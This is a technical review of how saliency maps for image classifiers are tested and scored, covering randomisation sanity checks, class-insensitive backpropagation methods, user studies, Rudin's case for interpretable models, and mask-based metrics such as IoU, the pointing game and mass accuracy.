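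With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks had been randomized, but the rank correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost at once. The outline remains because gradient × input multiplies gradients by pixel values, as does Integrated Gradients with a black reference input, and an image of a digit multiplied by random numbers still looks like the digit. Someone who looks only at the size of the scores will therefore see a sensible map even from a network with randomized weights.

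The label test gave similar results. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed a little, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit when the network had memorised random labels. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge filter, which involves no classifier.

### How a backward pass loses the prediction

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why Guided Backpropagation behaves this way. Take a network with one layer of random filters. Let y be a small patch of the image, wᵢ the weights of filter i, and vᵢ the weight that connects filter i to the logit of the chosen class. The gradient on the patch is

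Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0

The condition is there because the ReLU switches off every filter that responds negatively to the patch. The remaining filters all respond positively to the patch y, so the average of many of them points in the same direction as y, which makes it a copy of the patch. In the true gradient, vᵢ is negative about as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the terms with negative vᵢ, so the remaining copies add up and the map reproduces the image. Choosing a different class changes which filters remain, but a different random selection has nearly the same average.

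Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 × 3 × 3 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1, and that making a random network deeper barely matters. Their proof doesn't apply directly to trained networks, whose weights are not random, but the behaviour carries over. They used Guided Backpropagation on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network, to make maps of a tabby cat photograph for several randomly chosen classes, and the maps were almost identical.

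Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in methods that pass back only positive contributions, including a popular version of LRP. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other neuron in that lower layer. An explanation of class A starts with all the relevance in the left neuron, and one of class B starts with all of it in the right neuron.

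| Layers passed | Explaining class A | Explaining class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the two explanations are nearly the same. Each layer mixes the relevance with non-negative weights, which can only bring the two closer together. Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Since software rescales heatmaps before displaying them, the viewer sees the same picture for every class.

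Negative contributions can prevent this convergence. If each neuron passed down 150% of its relevance directly and −50% to its neighbour, the total would still be conserved, but the gap between the two classes would double at every layer. The plain LRP rule, which keeps negative contributions, does not converge. A common version that subtracts some negative evidence but weights positive evidence twice as heavily still converges. "LRP" covers both rules that pass the randomisation test and rules that fail it, so readers of a medical paper that specifies only "LRP" cannot tell which kind was used.

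Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by sending pairs of random relevance vectors backwards through VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, on 200 images. For nearly all the methods with modified backward passes, the two vectors ended in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. These methods included PatternAttribution, which had done best in Kindermans and colleagues' input-shift tests. Randomising the last layer could reverse the sign of PatternAttribution's map but didn't change the pattern. DeepLIFT was the exception. It passes back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's vectors converged too, as their theory predicts.

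Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, treat the two mechanisms as one. Both discard negative terms during the backward pass, which makes the map more like the input image. They conclude that such maps show what information in the image the network uses for its decision. Their proof doesn't support this conclusion, because it concerns a network with random weights, which has not learned to classify images.

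### What survives the objections

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may too, simply because the digit is there, so similar maps from the two networks may both be correct.

They designed tasks in which the trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and its maps for the trained networks marked the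 object that determined the label. By this standard, it did as well as the plain gradient.

This shows that Guided Backpropagation does not entirely ignore the classifier, but it does not answer the criticism from Sixt and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld compared the trained network with a completely random one and with one that had not been trained on their task, so the early layers could account for the whole difference. Their experiments did not isolate the most important failure, the one in the last layer. They accept the principle that nobody should explain a model with a map that is independent of it.

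Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method that outputs fresh random noise every time would score almost perfectly, because SSIM falls to nearly zero when two maps are uncorrelated. Gradients are noisy in deep networks, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise. Binder and colleagues also cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes if its scores keep their signs.

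They also argue that a good map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part and g is the upper part, which the experimenter randomises. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so the pixel should score near zero before and after. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If two groups have the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large, and the larger activations push a randomised neuron up, the chance that the smaller ones push it up more is at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may hardly affect the output at all. Binder and colleagues found that the logits of such a network before and after randomisation were strongly correlated, so a faithful map should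 hardly have changed either.

They also found that the randomisation test ranks methods very differently from occlusion. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. This is a fair reason not to rank methods by the randomisation test, but it doesn't show that the methods that fail the test account for the prediction. In a photograph with one object, any map that marks the object will do well at occlusion, even if the map doesn't depend on which class the network chose, because blurring the object lowers the predicted probability.

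Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should have only two outcomes, an effect of randomisation or no effect. That seems right, because a map that stays identical while the output changes completely cannot explain the output, and none of the objections refutes this. But change is only a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes further and treats the low similarity of its maps after randomisation as a sign that they show what the model sees, although noise would also give low similarity.

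### The same map for different classes

A simpler check, which leaves the network intact, is to compare heatmaps for two classes on the same image. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one of the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and one of the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. A reader who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing, and Rudin criticises the habit of showing maps only for the correct label.

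Class insensitivity is easy to miss on standard datasets. Sixt and colleagues note that MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet images usually contain one kind of object, so a map that marks the object looks right for the correct class. They think class insensitivity may do little harm in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where the disease affects the whole brain and the map has no conflicting evidence to separate.

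In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) measured the class sensitivity of 15 methods on photographs of everyday objects, pets and flowers. They computed SSIM between each method's map for the correct class and its map for a randomly chosen other class. They also recorded how often the highest-scoring pixel was on the object.

| Method | Similarity of the two maps | Top pixel on the object |
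|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.00 | 78% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.98 | 84% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 91% |
| Gradient × input | 0.62 | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.61 | 71% |
| Gradient, with signs | 0.48 | 68% |
| Integrated Gradients, average over 16 noise references | 0.40 | 85% |

Deconvolution is an older relative of Guided Backpropagation. The figures for the first three methods come from one network and the rest are averages over two, so small differences mean little, but large ones are hard to dismiss. Guided Grad-CAM was the best of all 15 methods at finding the object, but its maps for a right and a wrong class were mostly the same. In Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM determines the general area and Guided Backpropagation fills in the detail.

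Low similarity is not a goal in itself. Binder and colleagues' point about noise also applies here and may explain part of the plain gradient's score of 0.48. Some overlap is also legitimate, since two dog breeds share most of their evidence. Nobody knows how similar the maps for two classes should be, so this check is better for identifying bad methods than for choosing between decent ones.

Subtracting one class's map from another's removes the shared shift in the logits, but Sixt and colleagues examined a version of LRP that does this and concluded that the convergence remains. If the two maps are nearly identical, their difference is small, and rescaling it for display makes it look like a full explanation.

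### Can people tell when the classifier is wrong?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested the common hope that an explanation will help someone notice a classifier's mistake. The 19 studies had 50 participants each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a classifier that is interpretable by design because it adds up evidence from small regions. The studies also tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which classify an image by comparing parts of it with "prototypes", patches of training images. The images showed birds, which most people can't identify to the species, and ImageNet objects.

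In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the classes to stop participants from relying on what they already knew.

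| | Believed, when correct | Believed, when wrong | Chose the right class, when the model was correct | Chose the right class, when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
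| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions. With Grad-CAM on birds, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. They could often pick the right class when the model was right, but did little better than guessing when it was wrong. Telling participants what was in the ImageNet pictures did not improve their accuracy, which mostly fell slightly.

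Kim and colleagues describe the agreement results as confirmation bias. The study can't show how much of people's trust in the predictions came from the explanations, because no group judged the predictions without them. Some people may assume that a computer is right. The results also don't show that the maps were unfaithful. When a classifier mistakes one bird for another, a faithful map shows evidence for the wrong bird, and there is no reason it should look worse than a map for the right one.

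Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four classes the model had predicted, a question that comes closer to testing faithfulness. BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap, so the heatmaps showed the answer. Yet on birds, participants identified the predicted class only 50.4% of the time when the model was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. Even an accurate explanation is of limited use if people can't read it. The participants were not bird experts and spent about seven minutes on a heatmap study, so specialists with more practice might do better.

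Participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM map matched the object's location. Despite their results, participants would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, and they asked for the larger margin when the stakes were high.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin concludes from problems like these that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and build models whose reasoning they can follow. The argument has five premises.

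1. Interpretability need not cost accuracy. With meaningful features in a table, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results led to larger gains because it exposed problems in the data.
2. Post hoc explanations can't be completely faithful. An explanation that matched everything the model computes could replace the model. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and it may reach the same answers from different features. Rudin's example is a model of reoffending that uses age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race, an explanation could reproduce its predictions by citing race, which the model never uses.
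3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. A heatmap shows where the network is looking, but not what it does with what is there.
4. Black boxes are hard to combine with outside information. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't see inside it may not know to adjust for that.
5. Extra complexity invites mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. Adding an explanation also means troubleshooting two models instead of one.

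*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) puts the conclusion even more strongly, doubting that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box.

The argument is strongest for courts and credit, where the inputs are a short list of facts, unlike a photograph. For image classifiers, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy, and the *HIVE* results suggest that this may not be enough. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are models of the kind Rudin recommends, yet participants were worse at picking the right class with them than with Grad-CAM. ProtoTree's similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's judgements of whether two patches looked alike. So even if its explanation is faithful, people don't see the resemblance it relies on.

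The claim that explanations must be wrong is too broad. It applies to a simple model meant to imitate a complicated one, but a heatmap usually has a narrower aim. An occlusion map, for example, accurately records how the classifier's output changes when a grey patch covers each part of the image. The objection that explanations leave out detail is harder to answer. The husky map and the flute map could both be accurate, and the reader would still not know why the classifier preferred one label to the other.

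*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends these methods as tools for science. Oh argues that scientists routinely learn from models that simplify, and that a method can justify a belief by being reliable, even if nobody can follow all its steps. An approximate explanation is useful if it suggests a hypothesis that researchers can then test. Oh also separates understanding a model from understanding what it models, and cares mainly about the second. The defence covers only properly validated methods in scientific research, so it conflicts with Rudin less than its title suggests. It doesn't help a judge who must decide soon and has only one unverified explanation.

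*Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks* gives a good example of what Oh has in mind. Most people, including most expert cardiologists, struggle to tell two models of pacemaker apart on an X-ray. People found it easy once a heatmap drew their attention to a feature that distinguishes the two. They could check the feature by looking at more X-rays, without trusting the heatmap. This check confirmed that the region is informative. It didn't show whether the network used that region, but that hardly matters for learning to recognise pacemakers.

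Philosophers have disagreed about whether heatmaps can help someone decide whether to trust a network. Sullivan argued that they can help to establish whether a model is suitable for its purpose. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* replies that a heatmap concerns one image and gives only local, linear information, so it reveals little about how the model works in general. The point about linearity applies more to gradients than to occlusion, but no single map can establish how a model treats other images.

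Heatmaps are better at identifying a wrong focus than at providing real explanations, according to *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*. In its example, heatmaps revealed that many models for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays used features outside the lungs, such as the marker for a portable machine, which tends to mean that the patient is sicker. A radiologist who sees that a map highlights the marker can cover it and run the classifier again to check whether the prediction changes. A map that highlights the lungs doesn't show that the classifier uses them, since a method that is insensitive to the prediction may highlight the lungs whatever the classifier uses.

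## How a heatmap is scored against a mask

Judging heatmaps by eye is slow and, as the husky and flute maps show, easy to get wrong. To compare methods over thousands of images, researchers compute a score for how well each map agrees with a mask. The formulas are the same whether the mask marks the object, the informative region or the used region, so a high score is evidence only about the region the mask marks. Different formulas also measure different kinds of agreement, so two reasonable scores can rank the same maps in opposite orders.

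### The scores on a 4 by 4 image

Take a heatmap with 16 pixels, in which the four bold pixels form the mask.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **4** | **3** | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | **1** | **0** | 5 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pointing game looks only at the highest-scoring pixel. It comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. A map scores a hit if its highest pixel is in the mask and a miss if it isn't, and a method's accuracy for a class is

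hits / (hits + misses)

Zhang and colleagues then average over the classes so that common ones don't dominate. The example is a miss because the pixel that scores 5 is outside the mask. The game's result depends only on whether a map's highest-scoring pixel is on the object.

Intersection over union, or IoU, compares areas. The user picks a threshold, and S is the set of pixels that score at least that much. With M as the mask and |·| as the number of pixels in a set,

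IoU = |S ∩ M| / |S ∪ M|

At a threshold of 3, S contains the pixels that score 5, 4 and 3. Two of them are in the mask, and S and M together cover five pixels, so the IoU is 2/5. To get a high IoU, a map has to mark an area of the same size and shape as the mask. A common variant, weakly supervised localisation, draws the smallest box around S and counts the map as correct if that box's IoU with an annotated box is above 0.5.

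Precision and recall separate the two errors that IoU combines. Precision is |S ∩ M| / |S|, which falls when the map marks pixels outside the mask. Recall is |S ∩ M| / |M|, which falls when the map misses pixels inside the mask. At the same threshold, the example has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/4.

Relevance mass accuracy doesn't need a threshold. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, define it as the share of the map's total score that lies inside the mask:

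mass accuracy = Σ scores in M / Σ all scores

The example gets 8/15. The ratio doesn't depend on how the score is spread within the mask. *Score-CAM* (2019) had already used it with bounding boxes, as the "energy-based pointing game".

Relevance rank accuracy, from the same paper by Arras and colleagues, is the fraction of the k top-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask, where k is the number of pixels in the mask. The top four pixels here score 5, 4, 3 and 2, and two of them are in the mask, so the result is 2/4, or 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so if the 5 were a 50, rank accuracy would stay at 0.5, but mass accuracy would drop from 0.53 to 0.13.

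The earth mover's distance takes account of how far the misplaced score is from the mask. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, scale the heatmap and the mask to the same total and find the cheapest way to move the heatmap's weight until it matches the mask. Moving weight costs its amount times the distance. Their score is

1 − cost / longest distance between two pixels

The example scores 0.87. If the 5 were in the bottom right corner, the score would fall to 0.73, but the other results above would stay the same.

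The next table compares the example with a uniform map, which gives every pixel the same score, and with a map that gives its entire score to the top-left pixel. Ties for a place in the top four are assumed to be broken at random.

| | Example | Uniform map | Top left pixel only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | no highest pixel | hit |
| IoU | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1 |
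| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.53 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Earth mover's score | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

### Choices made before scoring

Most of these formulas need one non-negative number per pixel. Many methods don't produce that, so someone has to convert their output first, and the choice of conversion can change the score even when the attribution method stays the same. Suppose the 5 in the example was originally −5, meaning evidence against the class. Taking absolute values gives the map above, with a mass accuracy of 0.53 and a miss in the pointing game. Setting negative scores to zero gives a mass accuracy of 8/10 and a hit. Min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest score from every pixel and then divides by the range. This turns all the zeros into positive numbers, and mass accuracy falls to 28/85, or 0.33.

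Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, keep the signs of the heatmap scores. They test maps on mosaics of four photographs, two of which show the target class, and assume that positive scores belong on those two and negative scores on the others. Their precision is the share of all positive score that falls on the target photographs, which is the same as mass accuracy with negative scores set to zero. Their recall is the share of the score on the target photographs that is positive, so it doesn't measure how much of the mask the map covers. Readers comparing "recall" across papers need to check which definition each paper uses.

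Many methods give each pixel of a colour image three scores, one per colour channel, which can be combined in different ways. Arras and colleagues tried ten. Summing the squares worked best for mass accuracy, and taking the largest absolute value worked best for rank accuracy. Squaring makes the highest scores count for more, which raises mass accuracy when those scores are inside the mask.

Resolution also affects the score. Zhang and colleagues tested some maps that were only seven cells across on the shorter side, so they enlarged the maps and counted a point as a hit if it fell within 15 pixels of the object. *There and Back Again* (2020) uses the same tolerance. For a square object 30 pixels wide, this margin quadruples the area that counts as a hit. Zhang and colleagues also blurred the noisier maps, which slightly improved their results. The method in *Understanding Deep Networks via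 Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) outputs regions of ones and zeros, which have no single highest pixel. For the pointing game, it adds up regions of four sizes and blurs the sum, so its result depends partly on the blur.

The choice of threshold can change the IoU more than the choice of method does. In the example, thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give IoUs of 0.50, 0.33, 0.40, 0.20 and 0. There is no natural threshold, so researchers often try many and keep the best for each method, which means tuning the method on annotated images. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) instead reports results for a range of thresholds. It uses a stricter version of the pointing game, in which every pixel above the threshold counts as a hit or a miss. Its own method came first when the threshold kept at least 67% of the map's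 total score. Reporting only a single higher threshold, which keeps less of the total, might have put a different method first.

Published values of the same score can differ widely. *Score-CAM* reports that more than 60% of its maps' score fell inside the object's box. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) measured 51.1% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, after min-max normalisation. *IS-CAM* (2020) used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and got 43.1% for Score-CAM and 42.7% for Grad-CAM with VGG-16. With ResNet-18, Grad-CAM was ahead by 0.1 points. Differences in the images, the networks and the normalisation could each explain part of the gap. Because the score for the same method differs by eight points between papers, a lead of less than one point within one paper means little.

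Mask size also has a large effect. Arras and colleagues tested a network that answers questions about rendered scenes of simple objects, such as what material a small sphere is made of, and used the object each question was about as the mask. They scored the heatmaps on all the questions the network answered correctly, and then only on those with masks of more than 1,000 pixels.

| | Mass accuracy, all masks | Mass accuracy, large masks | Rank accuracy, all masks | Rank accuracy, large masks |
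|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

The plain gradient has much lower mass accuracy than Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation over all masks together, but higher mass accuracy than both on large masks. Its rank accuracy is lower than theirs in both cases. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy is more than three times as high on large masks as over all masks, probably because its coarse blobs can't fit a small object. An average over a whole dataset therefore depends on how many large objects the dataset contains.

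### Why null maps are needed

A larger mask raises the score of any map, including one that carries no information. In the 4 by 4 image, a uniform map has a mass accuracy of 4/16 because the mask covers a quarter of the image. Its earth mover's score is 0.63, which looks respectable. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of a null map, a map made without using the classifier.

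Zhang and colleagues included a null map that always points to the centre of the image. Photographers tend to put their subject there, and on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the centre point was right 69.5% of the time. LRP reached 68.1% with one network and 72.8% with another. On COCO, whose scenes are more crowded, the centre point got 27.7% and LRP got 32.5% and 40.2% with the same two networks. LRP's VOC results would look much better without the centre point for comparison.

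A blank map can score higher than an explanation method. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) scored six methods against object masks, alongside maps filled entirely with zeros or ones. They used a version of IoU without a threshold, which takes the smaller and larger of the map and mask values at each pixel, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. On VOC photographs with VGG-16, the map of ones scored 33.7%, ahead of Grad-CAM at 28.8% and RISE at 28.6%. The paper also reports pixel accuracy, which is one minus the average difference between the map and the mask. This measure favours maps that mark very little, because most of a photograph is background. On COCO, the map of zeros scored 70.4%, higher than any of the six methods with either of the two networks tested.

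Clark and colleagues used null maps that depend on the image, namely the image itself and the output of two edge filters, which mark abrupt changes in brightness. They also used random noise. Their test images contain simple shapes on various backgrounds. When the background noise was smooth and the shape could appear anywhere, the Laplace edge filter beat nearly all of the 16 attribution methods. A uniform map controls only for the size of the mask, so comparing the methods with one wouldn't have revealed this. The centre point controls for where photographers place objects, and an edge filter controls for how much the object stands out.

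A stronger null map comes from a network trained to find the most eye-catching object in any photograph. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed such maps to some participants in a study where people judged whether a classifier's prediction was right. On ImageNet photographs, these participants judged correctly 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who saw Grad-CAM maps and 72.4% for those who saw only the classifier's confidence. The differences among the heatmap groups were not statistically significant.

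### When part of the object is enough

A classifier may recognise a cow by its head alone. A faithful map then marks only the head, so the body counts as missed when the map is scored against a mask of the whole cow. The map that marks only the top left pixel of the 4 by 4 image has the same problem. Its precision and mass accuracy are perfect, but its IoU is no better than the uniform map's. Its earth mover's score is lower than the example map's, even though nearly half of the example map's mass lies outside the mask.

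Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with two versions of their own method, Excitation Backprop, which passes positive contributions back through the network. The contrastive version subtracts a map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which usually leaves only the most distinctive part of the animal. With GoogLeNet, it won the pointing game on VOC with 85.1%, compared with 79.3% for the plain version. But in drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive version was wrong 57.0% of the time and the plain version 38.7%. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) presents a method that looks for the smallest region that matters, and warns that the method shouldn't be expected to do especially well at localisation or pointing for the same reason.

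IoU is a sensible score for a map meant to outline objects. For faithfulness, mass accuracy is usually better, because an unmarked pixel inside the mask is an error only if the classifier used that pixel, and an object mask doesn't show whether it did. Clark and colleagues added mass accuracy to their scores because the earth mover's distance still penalises such omissions to some extent. However, Fresz and colleagues point out that a map can get a perfect mass accuracy score by marking a single pixel inside the mask, even though such a map is unhelpful. Mass accuracy also relies on the classifier using nothing outside the mask, such as the grass around the cow.

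### Whether the scores are reliable

Psychologists have a similar problem when they test traits they can't observe directly, and Fresz and colleagues borrow two of their checks. The first is whether a score ranks the attribution methods in the same order on every image. They measure this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. When they used precision as the score and ResNet-50 as the network, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. With the smaller VGG-11, it stayed below 0.6. A ranking based on a few images may therefore not hold for other images, especially with some networks.

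They also checked whether the methods score low on the same images, as they should if a low score reflects something about the image or the classifier. Most of the rank correlations between methods were below 0.8, with no clear pattern. The higher correlations were mostly in mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, where all the methods did badly.

Different scores also favoured different methods, and no method did well on all of them. B-cos networks, which are built to produce their own heatmaps, had high precision but specificity close to zero. Specificity is the share of the score on the other photographs that is negative, and B-cos networks give hardly any negative scores. A score can also be consistent without being valid. For example, IoU could rank methods in the same order on every image simply because some of them always mark larger areas.

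Nguyen and colleagues tested whether localisation scores are related to how often people judge a prediction correctly after seeing its heatmap. On photographs that the classifier got right, they correlated people's accuracy with the pointing game, IoU and weakly supervised localisation. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for the extremal perturbation method on both collections. This is good evidence that localisation scores don't predict how useful a map is to people. As with the *HIVE* studies, it is not evidence about whether the maps are faithful.

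A mask-based score depends on the classifier as well as the attribution method. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that in the pointing game, an attribution method can only be as good as the classifier it explains. Arras and colleagues found that LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when they kept only the answers the network was almost certain about. DFKI, a German AI research centre, repeats the advice to score only correct and confident predictions in its catalogue of evaluation methods. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it leaves out the mistakes, which are often the predictions people most want explained.

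## Masks drawn by people on photographs and medical scans

Many image collections come with boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects, and these are the easiest masks to get for photographs. Medical masks are harder to get, since an expert has to draw them. Both kinds of mask mark the object region. Researchers disagree about how much such a mask can show about a heatmap, partly because of what the annotators were asked to mark.

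### How people make the masks

A box is the quickest annotation to draw, but it also includes background between the object and the box's edges, so measuring IoU against large boxes favors heatmaps that cover a large area. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested heatmaps on PASCAL VOC photographs in which the boxes covered 44.4% of the image on average. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that spreads its score widely, had an IoU of 42.8%, compared with 26.1% for the team's own, more concentrated maps. In the pointing game, the concentrated maps scored higher, with 94.7% against 88.2% for Grad-CAM++.

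An outline excludes the background but gives every part of the object equal weight. To find out which parts people consider important, Mohseni, Block and Ragan asked ten people per image to draw around the areas that explain the object (*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, 2021). They combined the ten drawings into a mask in which a pixel's value rises with the number of people who selected it. They made these masks for 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, 50 for each of its 20 classes, and for 100 from ImageNet. In images of animals, people tended to select the face.

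Pooling can change a heatmap's score considerably. Suppose a photograph consists of four equal areas: a cow's head, its body, its legs and the grass. All ten annotators select the head, five also select the body, and nobody selects the legs or the grass. The pooled mask then has the values 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 for the four areas, while the cow's outline has 1, 1, 1 and 0. Mohseni and colleagues score a map as 1 minus its average difference from the mask. A map that marks only the head gets 0.5 against the outline and 0.875 against the pooled mask.

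They also trimmed each pooled mask to the object's exact outline to remove drawing mistakes. This also removes any background that people selected on purpose, so the masks can't record that several annotators thought the road was evidence for a car.

Eye tracking does not require people to draw masks. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) used recordings of where people looked while they identified the architectural style of Mexican buildings. The recordings were available for 284 photographs. People can look at part of a building without using it to identify the style, so these maps show attention more directly than they show reasons.

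On medical scans, experts mark the signs of disease, and several experts often mark the same scan. When they disagree, a common rule is to keep a region if at least half of them marked it.

### Photographs, scans and factory parts

For *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected eight datasets with masks from these sources, trained classifiers on each, and scored six attribution methods. The table gives their results for Grad-CAM and RISE with ResNet-18, a small standard network.

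| Task | Images | Source of the masks | IoU, Grad-CAM | IoU, RISE | Pointing game, Grad-CAM | Pointing game, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 5,000 | Five annotators | 0.13 | 0.34 | 31% | 33% |
| Natural or urban scene | 5,000 | Five annotators | 0.37 | 0.54 | 48% | 36% |
| Lung nodule or none | 5,250 | Up to four radiologists | 0.10 | 0.13 | 24% | 27% |
| Pancreatic tumour or none | 361 | Medical student, corrected by a radiologist | 0.06 | 0.12 | 21% | 25% |
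| Banned item in luggage or none | 17,654 | Boxes from security inspectors | 0.12 | 0.15 | 70% | 63% |
| Breed of cat or dog | 7,390 | Outlines | 0.16 | 0.19 | 32% | 37% |
| Human action | 11,511 | Existing annotations | 0.40 | 0.44 | 40% | 43% |
| Everyday object | 4,318 | Outlines | 0.50 | 0.54 | 22% | 26% |

The masks in these datasets mark different things. For the first two tasks, annotators highlighted the areas they believed contributed to the classification, and other people reviewed their work. About 3,500 and 3,100 of the images, respectively, have such masks. For pets and everyday objects, nobody was asked to mark the reasons for a classification. The outline of the whole animal is used as the explanation of its breed, although a person who knows cats would probably point to the ears or the coat.

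RISE had the highest IoU of the six methods on five of the eight datasets. All six did badly on the medical scans, where IoU never rose above 0.15. According to the paper's discussion, Grad-CAM did better than the other methods on these scans, but in the paper's results it had the lowest IoU of the six on both medical datasets.

The absolute numbers should be read with caution because the benchmark includes no null maps. Its everyday objects come from PASCAL VOC, where the centre point alone scored 69.5% in the original pointing game. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured 89.0% for Grad-CAM on VOC photographs, using boxes as ground truth. The 22% in the table is far below both. Different photographs, networks and masks could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

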